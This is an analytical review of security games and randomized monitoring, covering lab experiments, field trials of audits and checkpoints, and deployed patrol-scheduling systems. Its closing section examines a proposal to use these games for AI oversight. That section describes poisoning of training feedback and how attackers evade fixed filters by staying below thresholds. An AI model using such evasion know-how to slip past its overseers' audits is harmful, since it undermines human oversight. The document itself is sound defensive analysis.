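Nguyen and colleagues addressed the objection by repeating their eight-target games with experts who had served or were still serving in an elite unit of Israel's Intelligence Corps. Each result draws on the choices of 27 experts on average. The experts had higher expected payoffs than the Mechanical Turk workers in 34 of 44 games, but the difference was small. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the workers, so a one-point advantage made the experts 2.5 times as likely to choose a deployment and the workers 2.2 times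 as likely. Against the experts, the policy designed for a rational attacker did worse than the policy based on the new formula on all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly worse on 19.

This is the best evidence that the mistakes aren't just due to carelessness or inexperience. It isn't conclusive, because the experts were also playing for points, alone and without months to prepare. The advantage over MATCH also shrank from 13 wins and 1 loss to 6 wins and 3 losses when experts replaced the workers, although the formula still used the workers' weights.

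Another limitation of all these experiments is that the researchers set the payoffs, so the simulated defender knew exactly what each door was worth to the attacker. Outside the laboratory, an analyst who sees an unexpected attack can't easily tell whether the attacker made a mistake or valued the targets differently than the analyst had assumed.

#### Policies that need less psychology

A defender who doubts the laboratory results can choose a policy that relies less on them. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, point out that researchers don't agree on which model best reflects human errors. They train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past attacks, without choosing a model first. They tested it on simulated attackers who followed anchoring, quantal response or prospect theory, with 5,000 past examples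 for each game.

MATCH and the maximin policy need no such data. Sinha and colleagues describe another option, *monotone maximin*, which covers many models of behaviour. The defender assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to strike a deployment with a higher payoff for him as one with a lower payoff, and prepares for the worst behaviour that fits this assumption. With coverages of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 for A, B and C, her expected loss against such an attacker is at most 4.63, compared with 5.5 if he might strike anywhere.

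Real people may not follow even this weak rule. Under the same policy, Nguyen and colleagues' weights predict more attacks on A than on B because A has less coverage and a larger reward, even though B gives the attacker a higher expected payoff.

The defender may not have to decide which model is right. The table gives her expected loss under the two policies for A, B and C:

| Attacker | Best published policy | Coverages of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 |
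|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 4.78 | 4.33 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' weights | 3.37 | 3.20 |

The second policy lowers the defender's payoff by 0.18 if the attacker is as rational as the theory assumes, and raises it by 0.45 or 0.17 if he behaves more like the volunteers. COBRA's policies for attackers who have seen nothing are much riskier, because they gain by leaving some doors almost unguarded, and a determined attacker would look for those doors.

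## Field trials of announced and unpredictable inspections

People risk more in field trials than in laboratory experiments, where volunteers lose a few cents when a guard catches them. In the field, officials have risked their careers, drivers their vehicles and fishmongers a fine. Researchers randomly varied how often inspectors came or what people heard about inspections beforehand. The trials provide evidence on the predictions that people offend less when they expect an inspection and that they work around inspections they can foresee. Researchers can measure how people respond, but they can't tell whether it is their best response, because nobody knows offenders' payoffs outside the laboratory.

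### Announcing an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. The state audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, Olken's team announced before construction began that the agency would certainly audit the road. He randomized by subdistrict rather than by village because officials in villages near an audited one might have expected an audit too.

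Engineers later dug samples out of each finished road, estimated what the materials and labour had really cost, and compared this with the village's accounts. They also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and gravel goes missing in honest construction. The table gives the share of spending they couldn't account for, with intervals calculated from Olken's standard errors:

| | No announcement | Audit announced | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
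|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 | −17.1 to 0.1 |
| Road and attached works, such as drains | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 | −17.5 to −0.7 |

When Olken compares only subdistricts in the same district and at the same stage of the programme, the estimate for the road alone shrinks to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The estimate that includes attached works stays at 9 points.

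The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Some villages had already been audited once during construction, but they did no better than villages that had only been warned. Olken concludes that the threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered, reduced the losses.

No agency could afford to make audits certain everywhere. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) tested a more realistic policy with Brazil's federal audit agency. In May 2009 the agency randomly selected 120 municipalities and wrote to tell their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. Their annual audit risk was therefore 25%, compared with about 5% in the rest of the country. The agency held the draw in public with a national lottery's machinery, much like the verifiable draw described earlier as a way to make a promise believable.

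Zamboni and Litschig compared the 30 treated municipalities that the agency later audited with 90 audited municipalities that had faced the usual audit risk. The higher risk reduced the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 17), from 18%. The share of individual purchases with signs of corruption fell by about 15 points (interval 5 to 25), from 32%.

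Both trials compare only two levels of risk. A Danish trial, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), varied the audit probability stated in letters to taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 selected income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters raised the income that people reported, and the effect was larger when the stated probability was higher. The model predicts this if people differ in how much they stand to gain from evading tax, because each increase in coverage then deters a few more of them.

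### Why some audits deterred and others didn't

Nearly 20% of the money was still missing in Indonesian villages that were certain to be audited. One reason is that the detection rate was low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, which doesn't prove theft. Their paperwork scores correlated with the engineers' findings, so Olken thinks the auditors noticed corruption but couldn't prove it.

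Penalties were also mild. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main threat was that auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending went missing in their villages when an audit was coming.

The Brazilian trial allows a cleaner comparison, because the audit risk rose by the same amount for everything a municipality did:

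| Activity | Irregularities at the usual risk | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 32% of purchases | about 15 points lower |
| Health care | about half of households got too few visits from health workers | none found |
| Cash benefits | 14% of households got the wrong amount for their income | none found |

Zamboni and Litschig attribute the differences to what an audit can prove and the penalties that follow. Purchasing officials must document every step and can go to prison for fraud. Health workers who skip visits can at worst lose their jobs, and they can dispute what patients say. If an audit could prove absence in one case out of ten, raising the audit rate from 5% to 25% would raise coverage, the chance that an absence is proven, only from 0.5% to 2.5%. Families on cash benefits had few irregularities to begin with, perhaps because neighbours and local officials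 can see how many children they have and roughly what they earn.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't vary the penalties or the quality of the evidence, so they haven't tested it directly. The health result is also imprecise. The interval for missed visits runs from 21 points fewer to 21 points more, so a useful reduction is still possible. The interval for wrong benefit payments is much narrower, from 6 points fewer to 7 more.

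*Unwilling or unable to cheat* reports a similar divide in Danish tax returns. People evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, but on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported about 95% of income, so overall evasion was roughly 2%. Third-party reporting works like a constant monitor and lets the authority concentrate its auditors on the remaining 5%.

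#### Adding a second kind of monitor

In the basic model, a second monitor adds to the coverage of the first. Olken also tried to recruit villagers as monitors, by distributing several hundred invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, but missing materials didn't fall. Materials made up most of the cost, so total losses hardly changed. Olken suspects that villagers came to protect their own wages and left it to others to monitor the materials.

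Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that involving villagers had a large effect where no audit was due, but no effect where an audit was due. They argue that people stop watching when they expect a professional to do it. If they are right, an agency that counted both villagers and auditors at full value would overestimate its coverage.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

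The model's case for randomising is that offenders move away from a monitor whose place they know. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested this with a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where such checks had been almost unknown. The trial covered 223 police stations in two waves, in 2010 and 2011. Before the draw, each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned stations by lot to one of three groups:

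- **Fixed.** Every checkpoint was on the best road.
- **Rotating.** Checkpoints moved among the three roads on random days.
- **Control.** There was no campaign.

In the main wave, stations were also randomly assigned to run one to three checkpoints a week for either two or three months. Nobody announced the campaign, so drivers had to learn about it by encountering the police.

Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. The paper's abstract credits these figures to the rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives larger ones for that group:

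| Compared with control stations | Fixed | Rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time accidents | no significant change | −35% (p < 0.003) |
| Night-time deaths | no significant change | −36% (p < 0.08) |
| Drunk drivers caught on the second-best road just after the campaign | −32% | −63% |

The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which are rarer.

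These effects came from fairly low coverage. With two checkpoints a week spread over three roads, a driver had about a 10% chance of meeting one on a given road on a given evening. Police stopped 13% of passing vehicles, so the chance of being stopped was a little over 1%. Drivers may have reacted to the delay at checkpoints as well as the fine, and those who had never seen a checkpoint probably couldn't tell how rare they were.

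Drivers learned quickly. In the fixed group, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they set up the checkpoint, while in the rotating group more frequent checks did not reduce the number caught. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a model of how drivers form beliefs and found that drivers had started with only a weak idea of how often police would check the main road, so a few encounters were enough to change their minds.

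The last row of the table shows that police caught a third fewer drunk drivers on the second-best road. The simplest version of the theory predicts the opposite, because an attacker who knows that the only checkpoint is on the best road should switch to the second-best. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met the police on one road wrongly concluded that others might be risky too, which helped the police. They estimate that the effect on the second road lasted only 39 days after the fixed checkpoints ended. These figures come from the 109 stations that carried out the final check, about 60% of those due to do so.

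The researchers then used their model of drivers to look for better policies than the two they had tried. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would last 100 days, long enough to convince them that police also checked the less likely roads. If drivers had known the campaign's true intensity and length, 20 days would have been enough, with 90% of the checkpoints on the favourite road. Banerjee (2017) reported an earlier version of the calculation in the trial's registry entry, which put half the checks on roads with less offending. These policies all come from simulations, and the trial did not test them.

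### When inspections teach people to evade them

Every September, Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, while it reproduces. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the fisheries authority to randomly assign inspections to street markets. They also varied how often inspectors came and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. To measure illegal sales, they sent surveyors who posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake.

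Inspections reduced illegal sales without ending them. Predictable visits became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Moving took little effort because vendors in Chile belong to groups that set up in different neighbourhoods on different weekdays.

More frequent visits should have made evasion harder, but they were less effective than rarer ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning from each visit. Some vendors sold the hake from a hiding place, and every inspection gave them another chance to find out where inspectors don't look.

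Their model shows how this can undo deterrence. A vendor gains *v* from selling hake and pays a fine Ω if an inspector finds it. He can also spend *c* on hiding the fish, which lets him escape the fine with probability *g*. If he expects an inspection with probability θ, his options are worth

- *v* − Ωθ if he sells openly;
- *v* − Ωθ(1 − *g*) − *c* if he hides the fish;
- 0 if he doesn't sell.

Suppose *v* is 10, the fine is 40 and hiding costs 2. The vendor stops selling once he expects inspections at the following rates:

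| Share of fines he can escape by hiding the fish | Inspection rate that deters him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 40% |
| 3/4 | 80% |

An inspection rate of 30% deters this vendor at first, but he starts selling again once he has learned to escape half the fines, even though the inspections haven't changed. The more visits he has seen, the larger the share of fines he can escape, so frequent inspections make him resume selling sooner. In the basic model the detection rate is fixed, and more monitoring can only raise coverage, the share of days with an inspection. Here more monitoring also lowers the detection rate, which can outweigh the gain in coverage.

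The model assumes that a vendor learns as much from visits on days when he sells nothing as on days when he has fish to hide. If he had to risk a fine to find the loopholes, he would learn more slowly, and frequent inspections would look better.

Kleven and colleagues found that Danish taxpayers who had been audited reported substantially more income the next year, and infer that they now thought another audit more likely. News of audits can also spread. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) studied Brazil's regular audit lotteries and found that past audits also affected corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media. People evidently learn from an inspection both how likely the next one is and how good the inspectors are. This seems to have helped the thorough Danish auditors, but it hurt Chilean inspectors who overlooked hidden fish.

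Monitoring can also fail because of the organisation that runs it. Zamboni and Litschig describe an Indian trial in which an outside group recorded whether nurses came to work. Attendance improved at first, but within 18 months the scheme had no effect because the administrators responsible for it had undermined it. Once the defender stopped keeping its commitment, nurses could miss work without having to learn how to evade the monitoring.

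The Chilean trial included an alternative to inspection, a campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. In the model's terms, the campaign lowered the vendor's gain instead of raising coverage. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated that it had two-thirds of the effect of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign.

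### Where the wrongdoing went

A fall in offences at the monitored place overstates the benefit if some offences have moved elsewhere. Researchers looked for this displacement in different ways, and their findings depend on how easily people could switch.

Officials in Indonesia couldn't move the roads to avoid an audit, but they could still favour relatives in hiring, because the auditors checked accounts and construction, not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages (standard error 6), and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely (standard error 3.4). Overall, 30% of households had such work. Olken thinks officials probably switched from theft to nepotism, though he can't rule out that those under scrutiny hired people they trusted to do the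 work well.

In Brazil, Zamboni and Litschig checked whether treated municipalities shifted spending to other sectors, other goods or later years, and found no sign of it. Their evidence is indirect because federal auditors don't examine money from state governments or local taxes, and too few municipalities had another audit soon afterwards to show whether officials compensated with more corruption later.

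They also had to measure corruption from the auditors' own findings, whereas Olken used engineers and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak used shoppers. Officials who expected an audit may have hidden corruption better rather than reduced it, and the findings would look the same in either case. But the effect remains when the researchers count only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as choosing a purchasing procedure that shuts out competitors.

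The study's cost-benefit estimate leaves out displacement. Raising the audit risk for 120 municipalities took 24 extra audits at about 50,000 dollars each, or 1.2 million dollars. If only a tenth of the money involved in corrupt purchases was lost, the audits saved about 6 million dollars. Even if officials had made up three-quarters of that amount through corruption elsewhere, the programme would still have paid for itself.

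Drivers in Rajasthan could avoid checkpoints by taking other roads. Traffic on roads with checkpoints fell by far more than 2 or 3%, the share of drivers who were drunk. Some of the sober drivers who changed roads may have had no licence, and others may have wanted to avoid the delay. Banerjee and colleagues don't try to value this inconvenience. They also cite a trial of extra police patrols on randomly chosen streets in Bogotá, which found signs that property crime moved elsewhere but little sign that violent crime did.

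### How closely the trials match the model

| Trial | Who faced inspection | What they knew about the rate | How inspections were spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | Builders of village roads | An audit was certain | Every project in the chosen subdistricts |
| Kleven and colleagues | Individual taxpayers | A probability stated in a letter | By lot |
| Zamboni and Litschig | Local officials | 30 of 120 municipalities | By public lottery |
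| Banerjee and colleagues | Drivers | What they saw on the road | All on one road, or equally over three |
| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak | Fish vendors | What they learned from visits | Predictable or not, often or rarely |

All five trials involve many people who each do a little harm, rather than one attacker looking for the best place to strike. A single attacker's switch from A to C can make the defender's loss jump, but among thousands of drivers or taxpayers, a small change in coverage changes the behavior of only a few, so the ties that matter so much in the theory largely average out. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a terrorist who has one chance and months to prepare, and such attacks are too rare to measure in a trial.

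Like Lazear's drivers, who stay on their own roads, the villages, taxpayers and municipalities couldn't trade places with one another. The Chilean vendors and, to some extent, the drivers in Rajasthan are closer to the mobile attacker of a security game, and they are the ones who gained from knowing where inspectors would be.

The researchers chose inspection rates that would allow clear comparisons, rather than deriving them by solving a game. Rotation in Rajasthan gave each road an equal share of inspections, whereas an optimal policy would normally give different shares to roads that differ. The success of rotation supports the general advice to be unpredictable, but not any particular set of coverage probabilities.

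No one compared the same inspection rate with and without an announcement, which is needed to measure the gain from committing openly. The Brazilian mayors faced a higher audit risk and received a letter about it at the same time, and Zamboni and Litschig acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. Banerjee and colleagues considered announcing the crackdown around randomly chosen police stations, but decided against it because they couldn't be sure that all drivers would hear of it in time.

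## Systems in use and proposals for new ones

Several American security agencies have used monitoring policies derived by solving a game. None of the field trials used such a policy, and the published evidence comes mainly from simulations, expert opinion and before-and-after comparisons. A group led by Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California, developed much of the software and wrote many of the evaluations. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) credits the systems with saving the US government over 100 million dollars and proposes using the same model to oversee AI.

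### ARMOR: checkpoints and dog patrols at an airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR ("Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes") in August 2007. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two versions. One places vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and the attacker chooses one of these roads or stays away. The other sends bomb-sniffing dogs to the airport's eight terminals.

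Security experts supplied the payoffs. For a road, these depend on how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker in the traffic there, how much damage he could do by coming that way, and what type of attacker he is. A well-financed group has larger payoffs than an amateur. The experts also estimate how likely each type is. They gave the researchers formulas that turn conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs, so officers don't have to enter new values every day. Because nobody could ask the attackers, their payoffs are informed guesses. The formulas are confidential.

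ARMOR solves a separate game for each time slot and draws a schedule at random from the resulting probabilities. Officers can force or forbid a particular checkpoint, require at least one, or edit the finished schedule. Frequent changes would undermine the commitment, because an attacker could learn the officers' habits. Jain and colleagues report that officers chose not to modify the schedules. However, officers objected when early schedules for dog patrols prescribed every detail, and responded better once the schedules left them some freedom.

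The strongest evidence for ARMOR is that it made checkpoints harder to predict. Before 2007, the police rotated checkpoints with some random changes. Jain and colleagues found that, in the old schedules, no checkpoint stayed in the same place two days in a row. An attacker who noticed this would have known each day which road would be safe to use the next day. ARMOR's random draw removes this pattern, regardless of what attackers want.

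A simulation with the airport's payoffs suggests that covering terminals unequally brings a large gain. ARMOR's policy with three dog teams gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11 over four games, compared with −1.47 for six teams spread evenly at random. These results assume that the model is right, because the simulated attacker was the rational one that the policy is designed for and had the payoffs that the experts had guessed.

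Checkpoints also found more offences after ARMOR was introduced. Police recorded 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the system started. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing many conclusions from this, because the number of checkpoints varied. It is also unclear whether success would raise or lower the count, because better checkpoints catch more of the people who carry drugs or guns but could also deter them. The count is also a poor measure of protection against attacks on the airport, since few of these drivers were planning one.

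The director of the airport police said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and his assistant chief told a congressional committee that it had helped make the airport safer. Outside security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. They knew the site well, but they could not observe attacks that ARMOR might have prevented.

#### Why there was no trial

Jain and colleagues decided against a trial that would have alternated the old and new schedules over long periods while everything else that affects security stayed the same. The trial would have raised ethical problems, and because attackers respond to what they have watched over time, switching between schedules would itself have changed their behaviour.

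Attacks are also too rare for their number to be a good measure of a policy. Suppose an airport could expect one attack every 20 years, and a better policy halved that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack would rise from 61% to 78%, so such a decade would be weak evidence for either policy. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) add in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the usual tests in computer science, such as speed measurements and optimality proofs, may be largely irrelevant to a system in use.

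### IRIS: marshals on international flights

The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) since October 2009, at first in a pilot programme for international flights. Each flight is a target, and a marshal covers a tour of flights that returns to the starting city. The program calculates the probability of placing a marshal on each flight, then randomly draws an assignment that respects flight times and marshals' home cities.

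Entering every flight's payoffs by hand would have been impractical. In one test with real flight data, a week's schedule had 2,571 flights and would have needed 10,284 payoffs. Schedulers instead rate attributes that many flights share, and IRIS combines these ratings into a value for each flight. This took 114 entries in the test, and the number doesn't grow with the number of flights. However, a mistake about one attribute affects every flight that has it. Schedulers can correct the payoffs of a single flight, ask for another random draw or reassign marshals themselves.

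The service evaluated IRIS internally, concluded that it met the requirements and started the pilot, but disclosed no details. Jain and colleagues published a simulation based on real flights, with invented payoffs and numbers of marshals. For the largest region, spreading marshals evenly at random gave the defender a payoff 19% lower than the best policy did. The simulation shows how the method performs on a realistic timetable, but the size of the gain depends on the invented payoffs.

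Air marshals fit the Stackelberg model less well than airport police do, because they work undercover and an attacker may never learn how often they fly a route. If marshals must fly fixed tours, the policy that is best against an attacker who knows it may therefore be the wrong one to use.

### PROTECT: boat patrols in harbours

An analysis division of the US Coast Guard found the Californian research while looking for a way to randomise patrols, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. The resulting system, PROTECT, has scheduled patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Jain, An and Tambe's *Security Games Applied to Real-World* describes the targets as critical infrastructure around the port. A schedule specifies when each patrol starts, which sites it visits and what the crew does there. PROTECT uses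 the quantal response model from the laboratory experiments to allow for attackers who make mistakes.

PROTECT's evaluation included two kinds of evidence that the earlier systems lacked. Analysts compared its schedules with schedules made by people, and a team of mock attackers studied the patrols. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that patterns common in the old schedules disappeared and that crews patrolled high-value sites more often.

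PROTECT is designed to produce more patrols at high-value sites, so this result shows that crews carried out the policy, but not that the Coast Guard had valued the sites correctly. Mock attackers may spot weaknesses that a simulation would miss, but they risk nothing, and their judgement of what would deter a terrorist is still an opinion. A comparison over time in one port also can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as the extra attention a test brings.

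### Airport security, train fares and wildlife

GUARDS ("Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security") is a system for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for more than 400 American airports. *GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, divides an airport into areas, such as ticket halls and cargo stores, each with its own list of possible security activities, such as screening employees or patrolling the perimeter. The attacker chooses an area and which of its activities to evade, and each one he evades lowers his payoff. Modelling attacks this way means the TSA does not have to list every conceivable weapon. Headquarters supplies the information that all airports share, and each airport adds its own.

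TRUSTS ("Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems") schedules ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, where passengers can board without passing a barrier. Jain, An and Tambe cite an estimate that fare evasion cost the Metro $5.6 million a year. In the model, riders know how often inspectors come and decide whether to buy a ticket, and the defender maximises total income from tickets and fines. Fare evasion happens every day, so inspectors could measure it directly instead of judging TRUSTS by revenue, which includes fines.

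PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans ranger patrols against poachers. Parks can count snares, whereas airports have almost no attacks to count. But rangers find snares only where they patrol, so if PAWS sends them to areas with more animals, they may find more snares even if poachers are setting fewer.

#### Which systems are still in use

Published accounts don't always separate tests from routine use. *Security Games Applied to Real-World* describes PROTECT as in use in New York, while the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) says it was still being developed and tested there. The introduction to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications* lists the TSA and the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department among agencies that use his group's methods, but doesn't say what stage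 GUARDS and TRUSTS had reached.

Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, gives the most recent dates for two of the systems:

| System | Documented use |
|---|---|
| ARMOR | Ten years of use up to 2017, with an upgraded version from 2014 |
| IRIS | In use from 2009, and still in use around 2012 |
| PROTECT | In use in Boston from 2011; Maya counts six years of past use |
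| GUARDS | Under test at one undisclosed airport in 2011 |
| TRUSTS | Under test around 2012 |
| PAWS | A 2016 paper that Kim and colleagues cite describes field deployment |

Kim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the air marshals, the Coast Guard and the airport police had deployed these systems, but this doesn't establish whether any of the systems are still in use.

### The claim of 100 million dollars in savings

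Kim and colleagues cite two papers for the savings: Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) and *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020), by von Winterfeldt, Farrow and others. Both papers come from work at CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funds. CREATE also developed ARMOR and PROTECT.

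von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list CREATE's estimates for all three systems:

| System | Cost (million dollars) | Median net benefit (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 1.1 | 29.0 |
| PROTECT | 0.7 | 35.5 |
| IRIS | 1.8 | 529.8 |

Kim and colleagues don't show how they arrived at "over" 100 million dollars. ARMOR and PROTECT together total only about 64 million, so the claim depends on IRIS, which brings the total to 594 million.

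Maya sets out the calculation for ARMOR. It assumes that the airport police needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards, with a quarter of the work at overtime rates:

| Benefit | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Two fewer teams | 3,031,891 |
| 15 more drug seizures | 130,000 |
| 15 more weapon seizures | 15,000 |
| Total | 3,176,891 |

Over ten years this comes to $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after subtracting the cost of developing and running ARMOR. Varying the uncertain inputs gave the median of $29.0 million.

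The smaller number of teams accounts for 95% of the benefit. Maya doesn't say whether the police cut their teams or only could have done so at the same level of security. His sensitivity analysis varies the overtime share, the years of use and the value of seizures, but not the halved number of teams. The simulation in which three dog teams did better than six involves a similar halving, but Maya doesn't link the two. In 2010, Jain and colleagues praised ARMOR for making it easier to schedule additional units, which suggests that the police may have used it to expand patrols.

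Without the staff cut, the benefits over ten years would be $1.45 million, not much more than the cost. They would be lower than the cost if each drug seizure were worth $1,000, as Maya states, because the 15 seizures a year would then be worth $15,000 instead of $130,000. Any savings on staff would also go to the airport police, who work for the city of Los Angeles, not the federal government.

Maya classifies the benefit of PROTECT as increased security at the same cost, rather than a cash saving, and values the port's reduced vulnerability over six past and four future years. This requires estimating how much less vulnerable the port became and what that reduction is worth.

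For the air marshals, Farrow and von Winterfeldt report that they can value a relative increase in security without knowing how secure flights were to begin with, "given the rationality assumption". The reasoning appears to be that a rational agency wouldn't spend more on its current security than it thinks that security is worth, so a percentage improvement can be valued by comparison with the budget. If the agency were overspending on marshals, this method would overstate the software's value.

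CREATE assessed its own products for the department that had funded them. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues say that peer reviewers judged the analyses favourably. They also report that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they selected, but Maya notes that an earlier group of ten, which included ARMOR and PROTECT, was not representative of the research the department had funded. The estimates support the claim that the systems may well have been worth their modest cost, but they don't show that the government spent 100 million dollars less.

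### A proposal for overseeing AI

Kim and colleagues, including Tambe, who is now at Harvard, present this record as a reason to use security games in AI safety. Their paper appeared in a track for new ideas at AAMAS 2026, a conference on software agents. It contains no experiments and leaves building test environments to future research.

They argue that most safety methods concentrate on the AI model and treat the people around it as harmless, although those who label data, evaluate models or use them may have their own aims. They propose three ways to allocate limited oversight:

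| | Defender | Attacker | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training feedback | An auditor with limited resources | Someone who corrupts feedback | Items of feedback |
| Assigning evaluators | An organisation that audits a model | Someone who exploits lightly checked areas, or uncertainty about where the model fails | Fields such as coding, medicine and law |
| Placing models | A provider with several models | Malicious users, or worst-case failures | Tasks or fields of unequal risk |

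Training feedback consists largely of people's judgements about which of a model's answers are better. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5% of this data meaningfully changed a model's output. Because attackers can evade a fixed filter by staying just below its threshold, Kim and colleagues suggest random audits that focus on annotators who behave unusually and on the items that most influence the model.

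Evaluators would use the game only to decide how much effort each field gets. Once assigned to a field, they would test the model by the usual methods, such as trying to provoke harmful answers. When a provider assigns models to tasks, its choice of model acts as the "monitor", and a task given to a less capable model is like a poorly guarded site.

#### Would the attacker see the policy?

Kim and colleagues accept that attackers won't know an audit policy in full. But annotators may learn which samples or coworkers auditors tend to recheck. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that it is cautious to assume attackers can observe the policy, because a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably also hold up when less does.

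As the example with A, B and C showed, such a policy limits the attacker's payoff but not always the defender's loss. The argument is stronger for feedback audits, where Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to make the model as misaligned as possible. That makes the game roughly zero-sum, so the policy limits the defender's loss too. The assumption would not fit an annotator who only wants to be paid for careless work.

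The assumption is harder to defend when the "attacker" stands for accidental failures, which don't change in response to monitoring. Suppose an organisation has one evaluator, who catches every failure in the field she is checking. A missed failure causes harm of 10 in medicine, 5 in law and 2 in coding. The weekly chance of an accidental failure is 1% in medicine, 3% in law and 12% in coding.

| Policy | Medicine, law, coding | Expected harm from one attack | Expected harm from accidents in a week |
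|---|---|---|---|
| Best against an attacker | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 3.33 | 0.37 |
| Best against accidents | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 0.25 |

The security game leaves out coding, where most accidents happen, but evaluating only coding would leave medicine open to an attacker. The organisation therefore has to judge how likely a deliberate attack is before choosing between the two policies. A model that treats accidents and attacks as one opponent hides that choice.

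#### Obstacles

Many of the difficulties Kim and colleagues name concern payoffs. Airport police could at least estimate the damage an attacker might do on each road. An auditor of training data would have to estimate how much a single item changes the finished model, despite noisy data, annotators who may collude and a dataset that keeps changing. Evaluators would need payoffs that reflect rare disasters, not just average error rates. A provider often doesn't know how risky each model is at each task, so it would have to learn this while the models were in use, and quickly enough to assign tasks in real time.

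Targets are also harder to list for a language model, which people can ask to do almost anything, than for an airport with a fixed number of terminals. Many tasks combine several steps, and some failures appear late or only when models interact, so the assumption of separate, independent targets may not hold. Reviewers such as human experts, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and Kim and colleagues say no common framework exists for treating them all as the defender's resources.

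It is also hard to learn from data how attackers behave, because records of past attempts to break a model's safeguards are limited and attackers adapt. Kim and colleagues add that security games assume a very strong opponent, and suggest studying what auditors could guarantee against more realistic opponents.

The simulations by Shang and colleagues and by Casheekar and Tangirala test related ideas about audits, but neither study covers training feedback, the assignment of evaluators or the placement of models.

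Feedback audits may be easier to test than airport patrols. A researcher could plant corrupted items in a dataset, audit it once with a game-based policy and once with simple random checks on the same budget, and compare how much harm remains in the trained models. As with the Coast Guard's mock attackers, the result would depend on how closely the planted attacks resembled real ones.
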